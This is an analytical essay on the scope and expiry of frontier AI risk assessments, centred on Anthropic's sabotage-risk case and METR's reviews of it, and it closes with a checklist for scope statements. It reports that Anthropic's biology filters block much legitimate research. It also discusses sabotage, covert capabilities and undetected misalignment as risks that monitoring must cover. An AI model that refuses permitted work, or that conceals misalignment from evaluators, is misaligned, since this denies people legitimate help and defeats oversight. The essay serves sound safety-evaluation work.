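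How long a verdict can last depends on the reasons for it. Anthropic bases its case on several claims, starting with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If a later model has them, the case has to rest on the other claims. One of these is only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has a pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Another is partly inferred from the good record of earlier models, which is weak evidence about a successor with new abilities. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its assessment.

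By the time METR's review came out, Anthropic had trained newer models. It finished training an internal model called Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express. Staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before. These estimates come from informal polls and interviews, and people are bad at judging their own productivity. But the estimates are still a reason not to apply a July finding that relied on the models' limited capability to October's models.

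The same problem arose a year earlier. In 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that the same held for future models within a specified scope. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed about the level of risk, partly because of the models' limited capabilities. METR had also tried to look ahead in its evaluation of GPT-5, which addressed the risk from "a new model, or near-future models", but its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) warned that extending the approach would take considerable work as models rapidly improved.

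METR's October verdict could include an expiry condition: "We think the risk from models in use on 15 July was low. This applies only to models no more capable than those, and lapses as soon as staff begin using a stronger one." Anthropic would then need better evidence about the stronger model's alignment or monitoring, because the argument that models are too weak to be dangerous becomes less convincing over time, while the case based on alignment or monitoring stays the same.

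### A result just under the line

Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up the company's own research is an example of an assessment with almost no margin. In August, the company told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

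Nobody can measure the acceleration of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, a difference of 1.5%, so "about two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

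Anthropic responded publicly to METR's November findings through Sam McCandlish, one of its founders. He wrote that many of the findings matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster.

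METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gives a conclusion, but outsiders can't work out their own expiry date for it because the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Anthropic later wrote in an amended stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #193*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the evidence showed that it already had, in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A safety margin of even 10% would have required Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed in August, leaving less room for dispute.

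### What margins cost

Wide safety margins delay useful products and set off false alarms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes both in a reply reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. Amodei thinks the company probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting. Its biology filters also block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point.

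The drawbacks Amodei describes are plausible, although he was answering a critic and had good reason to stress his company's sacrifices. Some of these drawbacks affect people outside the company, such as a researcher who cannot get help with an ordinary experiment. Frequent false alarms may also lead staff to ignore the next one or to press for a higher threshold.

The delay also helped many companies, which according to Amodei used those months to secure their systems before such models were widely available. A narrow margin would have given them less time. It can also let a dangerous model pass the assessment, and that harm is harder to see in advance.

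Suppose that 5 of 100 hypothetical models are dangerous. With a wide safety margin, a regulator holds back 25 models, including all 5 dangerous ones. With a narrow margin, it holds back 6, including 4 of the dangerous ones. The wide margin therefore delays 20 safe models, and the narrow one delays 2. If each of these delays costs $50 million, the wide margin costs $900 million more and stops one more dangerous model. The extra cost is worthwhile if that model would have caused more than $900 million in harm.

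The safety margin should differ from one risk to another, even for the same model. A wide margin is probably not justified for a model that writes slightly misleading advertisements, but it could easily be justified for one capable of taking down a power grid. Open weights strengthen the case for a wide margin because the developer cannot withdraw the model after a mistake.

A developer can also set a wide margin for minor responses and a narrower one for more disruptive responses. At 20 hours in the example above, it might only retest with a larger budget and monitor internal use more closely. It would delay a release or restrict access at a higher level, after the retest. A false alarm at the first level would then cost a few thousand dollars in computing and take some staff time, so the developer could tolerate many of them.

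### A checklist for judging a scope statement

Anyone who has to rely on an assessment can check its scope statement against these questions. A poor answer limits how the findings can be used, though it doesn't make them wrong.

| Question | A sound answer | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems does it cover? | Named models and versions, with the rule for choosing them | "Current AI" or "the frontier", undefined |
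| In what form did the assessors test them? | Tools, filters and access listed; internal models included or expressly left out | A test of the public product used to clear the whole company |
| For what date do the findings hold? | Separate dates for the end of the evidence and for the findings | Only a publication date |
| Which risks are out? | A list, with where else to find them | Silence, which readers may take as reassurance |
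| How hard did the assessors try? | Budget and methods stated, with a range of scores | One score from one set-up |
| Why is the risk low? | The share owed to weak capability, safeguards and good conduct | A rating with no ground, or one that rests on weakness but covers future models |
| How far ahead does it look? | Several doubling times, with scenarios for jumps | One trend line extended for years |
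| How wide is the margin? | A figure for each risk, with reasons | A result just under the threshold, reported as a pass |
| When does it expire? | A date that leaves time to retest and respond | "Until further notice", or no date |
| What would end it sooner? | Measurable triggers and a named person who must act on them | Triggers tied to tests that models already pass |
| Who can check it? | An outside reviewer with access, and a note of what the company redacted | A conclusion whose main evidence is secret |
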